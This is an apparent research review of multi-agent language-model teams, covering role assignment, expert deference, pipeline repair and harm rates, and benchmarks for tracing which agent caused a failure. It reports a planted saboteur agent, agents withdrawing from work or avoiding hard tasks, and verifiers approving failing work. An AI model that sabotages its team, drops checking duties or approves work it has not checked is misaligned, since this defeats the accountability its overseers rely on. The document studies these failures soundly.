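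Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, seem to find the opposite, because weak models gained the most from their method of self-organization. But their agents don't choose roles. Each agent first answers the question alone. Software then converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scores each agent by how close its answer is to the average:

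ψ_n = cos(r_n, r_avg)

Here r_n is the list for agent n, r_avg is the average list, and the cosine is higher when the two point in more similar directions. In the next round, agents with lower scores read similar answers from agents with higher scores. In one test, reading the top agent's answer raised another agent's chance of solving the problem from 49 to 69 percent. A weak model can benefit because the software decides who reads whom, so the model doesn't have to assess its own strengths.

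The method depends on correct answers being similar to one another and wrong answers being different from one another. This was true of the math problem Tastan and colleagues examined, where Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, made many different mistakes over 100 attempts. It wouldn't be true of the forged invoice, because all three agents would read the same false account number and agree on it. An agent that doubted the number would get the lowest score.

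### Five thousand role names

Agents in Dochkina's experiments didn't settle into regular jobs when they were free to choose. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names, and 64 agents used 5,010, more than half of which appeared only once. In one set of ten tasks, 16 Claude agents used 115 names.

These figures count names, so "security risk analyst" and "risk analyst for security" would count as two roles. The paper doesn't report how different the work behind the names was. A role also includes more than its name. Under Sequential, an agent's place in the workflow stays fixed, and Dochkina doesn't describe giving agents different permissions or duties to check one another.

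Even so, thousands of names would be a problem for a manager, because nobody can test 5,006 roles in advance, and it is hard to tell from a name that appears once in a trace what the agent was supposed to do. If B called itself "vendor integrity reviewer" on the day of the bad payment, the manager could not tell from the name whether B's duties included comparing account numbers. The trace would have to store the duties B took on along with the name.

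Agents could also decline to work. In one experiment with Sequential, 60 agents contributed nothing, and 38 of them had chosen to withdraw. (A caption in the paper gives this voluntary share as 38 percent, but 38 out of 60 is 63 percent.) Under Coordinator, 60 agents also contributed nothing, but the coordinating agent had excluded them all. In teams of 256, about 45 percent of agents were idle, which kept costs down.

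Dochkina associates voluntary withdrawal with better results, but the comparison is again between Sequential and Coordinator, so the difference may come from the finished work that Sequential agents could read. Withdrawal is harmless when 15 other agents can write the same paragraph, but dangerous when the agent that withdraws is the only one checking something. If B decides it has nothing to add to an invoice, the invoice still lacks an approval and C shouldn't pay it.

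### What the experiment leaves open

Dochkina had all the tasks generated for the experiment. This makes it easier to compare protocols under the same conditions, but a judge can only assess whether a security plan looks complete and usable, because nobody carried it out to see if it worked. With an invoice, by contrast, someone can check whether the supplier received the $4,800.

No human checked the judge's scores either. Dochkina acknowledges that language models may rate long answers higher, and Sequential could benefit from that if each agent adds to what it has read. Elsewhere in the paper, a weak model oddly outscored a much stronger one. In teams of 32 with a preset structure, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689. Dochkina takes this as a sign that strong models perform worse when they can't organize themselves. But the judge may have had trouble scoring Claude's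 answers, or limits on access to some models, which the paper mentions without naming the models, may have left tasks unfinished. A planned check of 50 to 100 tasks by human graders would help.

The best protocol also keeps the order of the agents fixed. Somebody has to choose that order, and it matters which agent comes last, because only the last agent can read all the earlier work and catch mistakes in it. Dochkina doesn't report whether a different order would change the scores. Taking turns is also slow in a large team, so Dochkina suggests letting small groups work at the same time, with each group reading what earlier groups finished.

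Dochkina also tested resilience in teams of 32 agents. Quality recovered within one round after a team lost a random or central agent, and after a different model replaced a quarter of the agents. Sequential had the highest resilience score of the four protocols, 0.829 against 0.774 for Coordinator. Resilience helps keep the work going, but a team can recover from a bad agent without anyone learning which agent was bad. The experiment measured quality, time, cost, risk and relevance to the mission. It didn't test whether anyone could trace an error to the agent that made it.

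### Teams that don't listen to their expert

A self-organizing team should at least notice which member knows most and follow that member's advice. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of four agents with no assigned roles do this. Each agent first answered alone. The team then discussed the problem for four rounds, and each agent gave a final answer. The majority answer counted as the team's.

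The first tests came from research on human groups. In one, a spacecraft has crashed on the moon and the team must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. The researchers gave one agent NASA's reasoning about every item. They told the others who the expert was, and told them to start from its complete ranking and avoid compromises. A ranking's error is the total number of places by which its items are out of position. The expert alone averaged an error of 14.8, and the team averaged 25.4. In a similar test about a fire on a yacht, the expert's error was 20.0 and the team's was 30.6.

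The loss came from mixing one informed agent with three uninformed ones, not from discussion itself. When all four agents had NASA's information, the team's error was 16.2, close to that of a single expert.

The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because other agents sought compromises instead of deferring. In one, the expert said a heating unit should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and had heated spacesuits. Another agent conceded the point but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. Across 30 conversations about the moon task, teams did worse the more often non-experts proposed a middle position (a correlation of 0.55 with the team's shortfall) and better the more often they deferred (−0.44). The pattern was similar in a test about electing a student president, but not statistically significant in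 the yacht test. Larger teams fell further behind their expert in all three tests.

Pappu and colleagues suspect that the models look for a middle ground because developers trained them to be agreeable. They didn't test this, which would require comparing the models with versions without that training. The moon and yacht tests used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so newer ones might defer more readily.

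The researchers also gave teams of different models 100 questions from each of five standard tests. Their headline result, that teams lost between 6.3 and 41.1 percent, comes from these. The calculation is

loss = (benchmark − team) / benchmark

and the benchmark is the share of questions that at least one member got right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, that was 47.5 percent and the team scored 28 percent, which gives 41.1 percent. This is a much tougher standard than beating the best member, because it requires the team to pick out whichever agent happens to be right on each question.

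| Test (percent correct) | Best single member | Team, not told who knows most | Team, told for each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

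Teams that had no help finding the expert roughly tied with their best single member on four of the five tests. They clearly lost only in mathematics, where two of the four members scored under 40 percent alone. Teams that knew which agent was best on each question beat their best single member on four of the five tests. According to the paper's summary, teams lost up to 41.1 percent even when they knew who the expert was, but that figure is for the teams that didn't know. The largest loss for teams that did know was about 24 percent.

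In the survival tests, teams seriously failed to use their expert, and in the question tests, discussion usually added little unless someone pointed out the expert. In practice, nobody can identify the expert for every question, but a company often knows which agent is best at a certain job and can give that agent the final say. Pappu and colleagues didn't allow this, because they gave each agent one vote. In the trauma unit, an attending who knew better than three residents wouldn't have to win a vote. Pappu and colleagues recommend explicit roles and workflows for current teams.

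Compromise did seem to protect teams against a bad member. The researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the team's results hardly suffered. They suggest that compromise weakens a saboteur's influence just as it weakens an expert's. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because each condition had only three runs and none of these teams included an expert, so no single team showed both effects. The saboteur's ranking was also as wrong as it could be, which should make it easy to reject. A fraudster would be more likely to change a few digits of an account number, and agents can't compromise between two account numbers because a payment has to go to one or the other.

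The software company Cursor reported a related problem with coding agents of equal status. The agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, which no agent took responsibility for. Cursor then separated the roles. According to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. This is one company's experience without a controlled comparison, but it fits the hospital finding that work suffers when nobody is in charge.

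### When a single agent does better

A team may also do worse than one agent, however it assigns its roles. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared teams with single agents in 260 combinations of model, task type and team structure. They kept the instructions, the tools and the computing budget the same, so a team couldn't win just by doing more work. The preprint of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), describes the five structures:

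- a single agent
- independent agents that never communicate, with software joining their answers together at the end
- a centralized team, in which an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks what they return
- a decentralized team, in which three agents debate with one another
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9 percent of the time and a centralized team 63.1 percent, because one agent could read the news while others studied company filings. In a Minecraft crafting task, a single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, while every kind of team succeeded only 17.0 to 34.6 percent of the time. The single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A centralized team used up its budget on messages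 because it assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Across all six kinds of task, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

The best predictor was how well a single agent did. Once it succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks, adding agents usually didn't help. This rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations on two further sets of tasks. One exception was office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9 percent of the time but a decentralized team reached 66.4 percent. Another was command-line computer tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34.4 percent of the time but a centralized team did worse, at 27.8 percent. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. As models improve, they will pass 45 percent on more tasks, and the case for a team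 will have to rest on something other than accuracy. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

The 45 percent threshold is for deciding whether to use a team at all, while Dochkina's is for deciding whether a model is good enough to choose its own role within one. A strong model could pass both, in which case it could choose its own role but the team would be unnecessary.

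To study how errors spread, Kim and colleagues also estimated from the traces how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent set at 1. The figure was 4.4 for centralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones, 7.8 for decentralized ones and 17.2 for independent agents. Their explanation is that an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it enters the final answer and debating agents can challenge one another, but independent agents have no such check. If three independent agents reported on an invoice and one misread the account number, the mistake would go straight into the combined report.

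Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks over a single agent at only 1.1 to 1.3 times, so the 17.2 doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The average success rates suggest an even smaller effect for most teams. Centralized teams succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, decentralized teams 47.7 percent, single agents 46.6 percent and independent agents 37.0 percent. So a central checkpoint was linked to less wasted work, but not to more finished tasks than debate.

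Working in a team did reduce some mistakes. A single agent left out something established earlier in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases, depending on the task, compared with 8.3 percent for centralized teams and 11.2 percent for decentralized ones. A makes this kind of mistake when its summary doesn't mention that the supplier changed banks last week. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4 percent compared with 1.8 percent for centralized teams. A team with both an orchestrator and side conversations seems to be harder to run than a team with only one of them.

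A team also leaves more for an investigator to read than a single agent does. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a decentralized team 26, a centralized team 28 and a hybrid team 44.

Comparing these structures doesn't test fixed roles against self-chosen ones, but the results matter for the invoice team. Preparing, approving and paying have to happen in order, so the job seems more like crafting an object than researching a company from several angles. One capable agent might well process invoices more accurately than three. The finance manager may still want three, because if one agent approves its own entries, the company has no second check on the money.

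## A fixed three-stage pipeline that records who introduced each error

A company that pays for a second check needs to know how often the check catches a mistake and how often it makes a correct answer wrong. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured both rates by storing every answer in a team with fixed roles and comparing each with the correct one. The rules for assigning blame are simple enough to apply by hand, and with a fuller record they would also work for agents that swap roles.

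### How the rules assign blame

A Planner reads a question and proposes an answer. An Executor reads the question and the Planner's answer and gives its own. A Critic reads the question and both answers and gives the team's final answer. If the Critic gives no answer, the team uses the Executor's, or the Planner's if the Executor gave none either.

Call the correct answer y and the three agents' answers P, E and C. An agent repairs an answer if it receives a wrong one and gives the right one, and harms an answer if it does the reverse:

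- Executor repair: P ≠ y and E = y
- Executor harm: P = y and E ≠ y
- Critic repair: E ≠ y and C = y
- Critic harm: E = y and C ≠ y

If the final answer is wrong, a further rule names the error's origin. It blames the Critic if E was right. If E was wrong but P was right, it blames the Executor. If both were wrong, it blames the Planner. Four invented questions produce every possible verdict:

| Question | Correct | Planner | Executor | Critic | Repair or harm | Error origin |
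|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What do 12 chairs at $45 cost? | $540 | $530 | $540 | $540 | Executor repair | None |
| 2. What date is 30 days after March 5? | April 4 | April 4 | April 5 | April 5 | Executor harm | Executor |
| 3. What does a $200 order cost after 10% off, then 5% off the rest? | $171 | $170 | $171 | $170 | Executor repair, Critic harm | Critic |
| 4. All but three of seven invoices are paid. How many are unpaid? | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | None | Planner |

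The verdict on question 4 is the least convincing. All three agents were wrong, and the Planner takes all the blame because it was wrong first. Nothing counts against the Critic, although its job is to find wrong answers. In the invoice team, A alone would take the blame for the lost $4,800 under this rule, and B's approval of the false account number would not appear in either agent's statistics.

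That gap is serious because checkers miss many errors. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which a Verifier made the final decision and found that Verifiers approved 49.4 percent of the failing work on which they gave a verdict. A manager could close the gap by adding a "Critic miss" flag for cases where E and C are both wrong.

Barrak's flags also can't show that the Critic changed the answer to question 4 from one wrong number to another. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that this happens often when models debate or review their own work. Across 14 sets of runs, 53 to 94 percent of changed answers ended up wrong, and nearly all of those had been wrong before the change. An agent that does this may have noticed an error, which is worth knowing even if it couldn't fix it.

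Finally, the rule relies on the order of the answers and doesn't test what caused them. The Critic in question 3 saw both $170 and $171 and may have sided with the Planner. To find out whether the Planner's mistake mattered, someone would have to rerun the question without that mistake.

### Simple and accountable pipelines

Barrak used three models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper calls the Claude model 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 4 in others.) Three models can fill three roles in 27 ways, and Barrak tested eight of these combinations on 673 multiple-choice questions. Of the questions, 127 were about programming (PythonIO), 263 came from standardized exams (AGIEval) and 283 tested logic (LogiQA).

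Each configuration ran in two pipelines, one simple and one accountable. In the simple pipeline, each agent received the question and the current answer and replied with a single letter. The accountable pipeline checked each agent's output, passed it on in a set format and stored the answer from every stage. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for the simple pipeline, then for the accountable one.

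| Planner, Executor, Critic | PythonIO | AGIEval | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 73.23 → 88.98 | 57.41 → 77.19 | 71.48 → 71.38 |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 99.21 → 99.21 | 81.37 → 90.87 | 79.58 → 80.57 |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 63.78 → 96.85 | 88.97 → 86.69 | 78.52 → 79.86 |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 61.42 → 97.64 | 88.97 → 89.73 | 79.58 → 79.51 |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 99.21 → 98.43 | 91.25 → 90.49 | 82.75 → 83.39 |
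| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 71.65 → 99.21 | 87.07 → 92.40 | 81.34 → 83.75 |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 71.65 → 98.43 | 91.25 → 92.40 | 78.52 → 82.28 |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 99.21 → 99.21 | 91.63 → 93.54 | 81.34 → 85.16 |

On PythonIO, the all-Claude team's correct answers rose from 78 to 124 out of 127. On LogiQA the changes were small, and the two losses were each less than one question. The largest loss anywhere was 2.28 points, or six questions. Barrak suggests that strict handoffs sometimes leave later agents too little freedom, but a loss of six questions could also be due to chance.

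Storing the answers can't have improved them. Barrak credits the gains to the structured handoffs, but those explain only part of the improvement. When Claude was the Planner in the accountable version, 96 percent of its answers on PythonIO were already right, compared with 54 percent when it answered the same questions alone. The Planner answers before any handoff, so most of the all-Claude team's 36-point gain came from how the accountable version obtained the first answer. Its instructions may have led Claude to reason more, or fewer answers may have been unreadable, but the paper doesn't establish which.

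Handoffs did matter for other teams. In the simple version on PythonIO, accuracy depended almost entirely on the last model. All three teams ending in Gemini scored 99.21 percent, those ending in GPT-4o scored 72 to 73 percent, and those ending in Claude scored 61 to 64 percent. Gemini had the right answer nearly every time, so the last agent seems to have replaced correct answers with its own. In the accountable version, GPT-4o kept Gemini's answers and the team reached 99.21 percent. GPT-4o scored only 89 percent as Planner, so it can't have reached 99.21 percent by itself.

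Adding agents improved the strongest model's results only slightly. Gemini alone scored 99.21 percent on PythonIO, 92.40 on AGIEval and 84.45 on LogiQA, and three copies of it in the accountable pipeline gained at most 1.1 points. Accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models and could take 20 to 25 seconds per question.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested handoffs more cleanly in *The Decomposition Tax*. They kept the model, stages and instructions the same and changed only whether later stages could see the original problem. One model, gemma-3-12B, solved 15 percent of a set of math problems when each stage saw only the previous stage's message, and 55.5 percent when every stage also saw the problem. In a related three-stage test, the same model lost 36.5 points when the first stage passed on a list of the quantities in the problem, but only 7 points when that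 stage was also told to list the relationships between them.

Seeing the original question also helps later agents recover from an earlier mistake. In a second study, *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step in the first stage. A pipeline of Qwen3-14B agents kept 37 percent of its normal accuracy if later stages saw only the previous message, and 69 percent if they also saw the question. Barrak's Executor and Critic always saw the question, in both the simple and accountable versions.

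### How often each model repaired or harmed an answer

Barrak reports repair and harm rates as a share of all questions, so an agent that rarely receives wrong answers looks bad at repairing them. The last column of this table therefore divides each model's repairs by the number of wrong answers it received, as derived from the paper's error counts. The Executor figures in that column are estimates because they assume that each model made the same number of planning errors in each of its configurations.

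| Model and role | Repairs, % of all questions | Harms, % of all questions | Repairs, % of wrong answers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude as Executor | 10.01 | 0.25 | about 49 |
| GPT-4o as Executor | 2.28 | 1.33 | about 8 |
| Gemini as Executor | 1.27 | 0.25 | about 14 |
| GPT-4o as Critic | 5.20 | 0.89 | 31 |
| Claude as Critic | 3.04 | 1.90 | 24 |
| Gemini as Critic | 2.66 | 0.25 | 25 |

As an Executor, Gemini seems to have fixed a larger share of the mistakes it received than GPT-4o did, although the paper describes it as a weak corrector. It mostly worked after Gemini Planners, which left it few mistakes to correct. The three Critics also differ much less in the last column than in the first. Harm rates likewise depend on which items are counted. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) found that one repair method broke 5.7 percent of all items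 in a logic test, or 7.7 percent of those that were correct to begin with.

The paper presents its rates as totals over all experiments, but they fit the AGIEval questions alone. Planners gave 377 wrong answers there. Executors repaired 101 answers and harmed 11, and Critics repaired 78 and harmed 19:

377 − 101 + 11 − 78 + 19 = 228

This equals the number of wrong final answers implied by the AGIEval accuracy figures, so the rates don't cover programming or logic questions.

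Barrak concludes that the Planner matters most, and error rates in that role did vary widely. On AGIEval they were 40.49 percent for GPT-4o, 13.43 percent for Claude and 7.35 percent for Gemini. Under the origin rule, at least 198 of the 228 wrong final answers are also attributed to the Planner. But all three agents got those questions wrong, so the same figure could count against the Critics, which received 287 wrong answers and corrected only 78. Some of the questions may have been too hard for all three models.

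Based on these rates, Barrak recommends Gemini as Planner, Claude as Executor and GPT-4o as Critic. That team did slightly worse than three copies of Gemini on AGIEval and LogiQA and equally well on PythonIO, at a lower cost.

### What the record would need if agents swapped roles

Barrak's rules need a known correct answer, but the finance manager may not learn the correct account number until the real supplier complains. Barrak suggests substitutes such as software tests or agents that verify answers. Other researchers try to find the agent at fault without a correct answer for each stage.

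The rules also require a fixed order of stages, because whether a stage repaired or harmed an answer depends on the previous answer. In Barrak's pipeline, the second answer always comes from the Executor, and the configuration shows which model had that role, so an answer's position identifies both the role and the agent. No team changed roles during the experiment, so the study can't show whether fluid roles would have made the answers better or worse.

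If agents swapped roles between questions, each stored answer would need labels for the agent that gave it, the role that agent held and the step at which it answered. The step identifies which answer the agent received, which is needed to count repairs and harms. The other two labels make it possible to calculate an error rate for each role across all the agents that held it, and for each agent across all its roles. When roles are fixed and each has only one agent, a role's error rate is the same as its agent's.

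Suppose agents A and B take turns preparing and approving 200 invoices, so each does each job 100 times. An approver makes an error if it approves a bad invoice or rejects a good one.

| | Errors when preparing | Errors when approving | Agent's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 10% |
| B | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| Role's error rate | 4% | 10% | |

The individual cells show that A has trouble only with approving, so the manager can keep A as a preparer and leave the approver's instructions unchanged. The totals are misleading here, because the agent totals make A look unreliable overall and the role totals make approving look badly designed. If B had also made 16 errors when approving, the instructions would be the more likely cause. If A had always been the approver, the manager would see a 16 percent error rate but couldn't tell whether A or the instructions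 caused it.

Real models differ by role in this way. In Barrak's data, Claude corrected about half of the wrong answers it received as Executor but only a quarter as Critic, while GPT-4o did far better as Critic. Part of this may be because a Critic mostly sees mistakes that an Executor has failed to fix. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, found an even sharper contrast on software tasks. When GPT-5.4 planned and MiniMax-M2.7 carried out the plan, accuracy was 44 points higher than they expected from teams using only one of the two models at the same cost. When the roles were reversed, it was 8.1 points lower than expected.

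Some systems already reassign roles for every question. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each model tries out for every role in a debate, the models score one another's attempts, and each role goes to the model with the highest average score. On graduate-level science questions, this raised accuracy from 58.93 percent for the best single-model team to 66.29 percent in one debate format, and from 54.24 to 59.15 percent in another, though the tryouts take extra model calls. The system already produces a list of roles and their holders for each question, so storing that list with the answers would be enough to record which model held each role.

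However, error rates from such a system could mislead a manager, because the models don't answer comparable questions in each role. If an orchestrator sends the hardest invoices to its best approver, that approver may have the worst record. The manager could assign a small share of invoices at random and compare the agents on those.

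## Finding the agent at fault in fixed teams and in teams assembled for each task

Barrak could count repairs and harms because every stage gave an answer that software could compare with the correct one. Most teams instead leave a wrong result and a log of dozens of steps in which agents planned, searched, wrote and commented on one another's work. Failure attribution means working out from such a log which agent caused the failure and at which step. Recent language models identify the right agent in roughly two-thirds of cases and the right step in a third to a half. Two benchmarks cover both fixed teams and teams assembled for each task, but neither gives good evidence that failures are easier to trace in one kind of team than in the other.

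### The earliest mistake that changed the outcome

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, supplied the definition that much later work uses. Let T be a finished run, with Ω(T) = 1 if the team succeeded and Ω(T) = 0 if it failed. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, let the team carry on from there, and call the new run T⁽ᵗ⁾. The action at step t was a decisive error if

Ω(T) = 0 and Ω(T⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1

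Several actions in one run can meet this condition, so the earliest takes the blame:

t* = min { t : Ω(T⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

The agent at fault is the one that acted at step t*. If an agent misspells a name in a search, notices and searches again, its mistake isn't decisive, because correcting the spelling wouldn't have saved the run. Language models often miss this distinction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DCFA* that existing methods tend to pick out small mistakes, such as an incomplete search, that a later check could have corrected.

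Human experts read 184 failed runs for the Who&When dataset and marked the agent and the step at fault in each. Their labels are judgments, because fault is defined by how the run would have gone if the agent had acted differently. Language models did poorly on the same logs. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step.

### Why short logs flatter teams assembled for each task

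Of the 184 failures, 126 came from teams that CaptainAgent assembled for each task, and 58 came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialist agents. The best step accuracy was 25.5 percent for CaptainAgent's teams and 8.8 percent for Magentic-One, so CaptainAgent's failures appear almost three times as easy to trace.

But CaptainAgent's logs had at most 10 steps, and Magentic-One's had up to 130. A random guess would pick the right step 19.1 percent of the time for CaptainAgent and 4.2 percent for Magentic-One. The best methods therefore beat guessing by 6.4 percentage points for the per-task teams and 4.6 points for the fixed one. As a ratio, they did 1.3 times as well as guessing for the per-task teams and 2.1 times as well for the fixed one, so which kind of team they handled better depends on whether the comparison uses differences or ratios. The best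 accuracy for Magentic-One, 8.8 percent, is poor in either case. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculated that always naming the last step would be right in 12 percent of the Magentic-One failures.

The two sets of logs also count steps differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CaptainAgent logs leave out the scheduling that decides which agent speaks next, while the Magentic-One logs split that decision into several steps. Leaving it out makes CaptainAgent's logs shorter, but it also removes evidence an investigator would want if the orchestrator gave a job to the wrong agent. Both sets contain what agents produced but not what they received, and Chen and colleagues judged that without those inputs, developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the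 184 failures.

### The same comparison with full traces

Chen and colleagues built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, in April 2026 to fix this. They ran CaptainAgent and Magentic-One on questions from the same two collections and recorded the full input and output of every step, along with each team's roster, instructions, tools and code. Of the 220 failures, 85 came from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, but its planning and tool-using parts are treated as separate possible sources of a failure.

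Three people with experience debugging such systems labeled the failures. Their initial agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so a model's answer that differs from the final label sometimes matches an expert's first opinion.

The table shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the final labels when it could look up individual steps in the trace. "Replay" means it could also rerun part of the failed task.

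| Information available (percent correct) | Per-task teams: agent | Per-task teams: step | Fixed team: agent | Fixed team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace and the task's correct answer | 67.1 | 30.6 | 67.0 | 30.8 |
| The same, with replay | 68.2 | 32.9 | 68.1 | 33.0 |
| Full trace, no correct answer | 58.8 | 24.7 | 61.5 | 26.4 |

The gap found in Who&When does not appear here. The logs are closer in length, averaging 20.5 model calls for CaptainAgent and 29.3 for Magentic-One, which fits the view that short logs explained most of the earlier difference. Equal scores don't prove that the two kinds of team are equally traceable, though, because the teams differ in much more than how they assign roles, and with 85 and 91 failures, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way. Scores for SWE-Agent, a single agent, were about the same, at 63.6 percent for the part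 at fault and 29.6 percent for the step, so having several agents may not be the main difficulty.

What the trace contains mattered more than the kind of team. Over all 220 failures, accuracy fell as the researchers took information away:

| What GPT-4o could read | Agent, % correct | Step, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 |
| No metadata (roster, instructions, tools, system design) | 57 | 23 |
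| No step inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Neither | 54 | 17 |

Removing the inputs lowers accuracy because the order of messages doesn't show what information each agent received. An agent is at fault if it ignored a warning, but not if the software never passed the warning on. Removing only the metadata, which includes the list of what each agent was supposed to do, lowers agent accuracy by nine points.

The teams did differ in when they failed. CaptainAgent's decisive errors were spread over the whole run, since it can go wrong when selecting agents, planning, coordinating or using a tool. Magentic-One's were concentrated early, when its orchestrator planned the task and assigned work to specialists. These early errors were the hardest to find. GPT-4o named the right step for only 8 percent of them, compared with 19 percent of Magentic-One's errors in the middle of the run and 52 percent of its late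 ones. A badly divided task can look reasonable for twenty steps, until a search returns nothing and the agent that ran it appears to be at fault. For CaptainAgent, GPT-4o's accuracy was fairly stable throughout the run.

When something goes wrong, the manager of a fixed team should probably read the opening plan first, but the manager of a team assembled for each task has no such obvious place to start.

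### A false figure that passes a verifier

TraceElephant also changed the rule for assigning blame, a change that matters for any team where one agent checks another. Suppose the finance manager wants a short report on a supplier before signing a long contract.

1. The orchestrator assigns the jobs.
2. A researcher finds that the supplier's revenue was $6.2 million.
3. A writer puts $62 million in the report.
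4. A verifier, whose job is to compare each figure with its source, approves the report.
5. The orchestrator sends it to the manager.

Correcting step 3 would have saved the report. Correcting step 4 would have too, because the verifier would then have sent the draft back. Both errors are therefore decisive under the Who&When definition, which blames the writer because its error came first. Barrak's rule for the three-stage pipeline would also blame the first agent to make an error.

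Chen and colleagues look instead for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

After step 3 the team could still succeed, because the verifier had an explicit duty to catch the error. The verifier missed the error at step 4, so it is at fault. This rule is role-aware because the verdict depends on what each agent was supposed to do as well as on what it did.

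The role-aware verdict is often more useful for repairing the team, because writers will always make some mistakes, and a verifier that lets a tenfold error through will let others through too. But this verdict leaves out the writer's mistake, just as the earlier rule leaves out the verifier's, so the manager needs a record of both.

The rules are less clear when no agent had the duty to check. If the team had no verifier, the writer is at fault under the role-aware principle, because no later agent was responsible for correcting the report. Under the formula, the blame could instead fall on the orchestrator, even though it was never told to check anything. It might have happened to notice the false figure before sending the report, so failure became inevitable only at step 5.

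The Who&When definition is also hard to apply here. If the orchestrator had appointed a verifier at step 1, before the writer's mistake, the report might have been correct. The orchestrator may therefore be at fault, depending on whether leaving a job unassigned counts as an action that someone could correct. If the developer built a team without a verifier, neither rule can assign the fault to the developer, because both choose among the agents in the trace. Legal responsibility is a separate question from fault under either rule.

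### Neither benchmark isolates a change of role during a task

Now suppose the team had a verifier, but after step 3 the orchestrator moved the verifier to an urgent job and sent the report unchecked. The writer is still at fault under the Who&When rule. Under the role-aware rule, the orchestrator is at fault because it removed the last planned chance to catch the error. An investigator who had only the roster from the start of the task would probably blame the verifier.

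Neither benchmark shows how often this happens. CaptainAgent can change its team between subtasks, so some of its failures may include changes of role, but neither benchmark reports these separately. TraceElephant's format isn't designed to record them. It stores one roster for the whole run and numbers each agent when its name first appears. If an agent changed jobs and kept its name, the roster would show only the old job. If its name changed with the job, the trace would seem to contain two agents. Someone might still find the agent's current instructions by reading the input to each step.

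A proper test would compare two conditions with the same model, tasks and logging, where the orchestrator can reassign roles midway in only one. Until someone runs this test, nobody knows how much such changes reduce accuracy in identifying the agent at fault.

Engineers already have a way to record when work passes from one worker to another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes numbering each period in which a worker owns a piece of work. The number goes up when another worker takes over, and the system rejects changes from a worker that still has the old number. If the trace kept that number at every step, an investigator could see which agent was responsible for verification when the report went out.

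### How good the current scores are

Newer models do much better on Who&When than those of 2025. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several in October:

| Model (percent correct) | Per-task teams: agent | Per-task teams: step | Fixed team: agent | Fixed team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
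| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

All three found the step more often in the per-task teams and the agent more often in the fixed team. The first result is to be expected, since the per-task teams' logs are shorter. The second rests on few cases. The percentages fit a test set of only 28 failures for the fixed team, which would mean Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of them.

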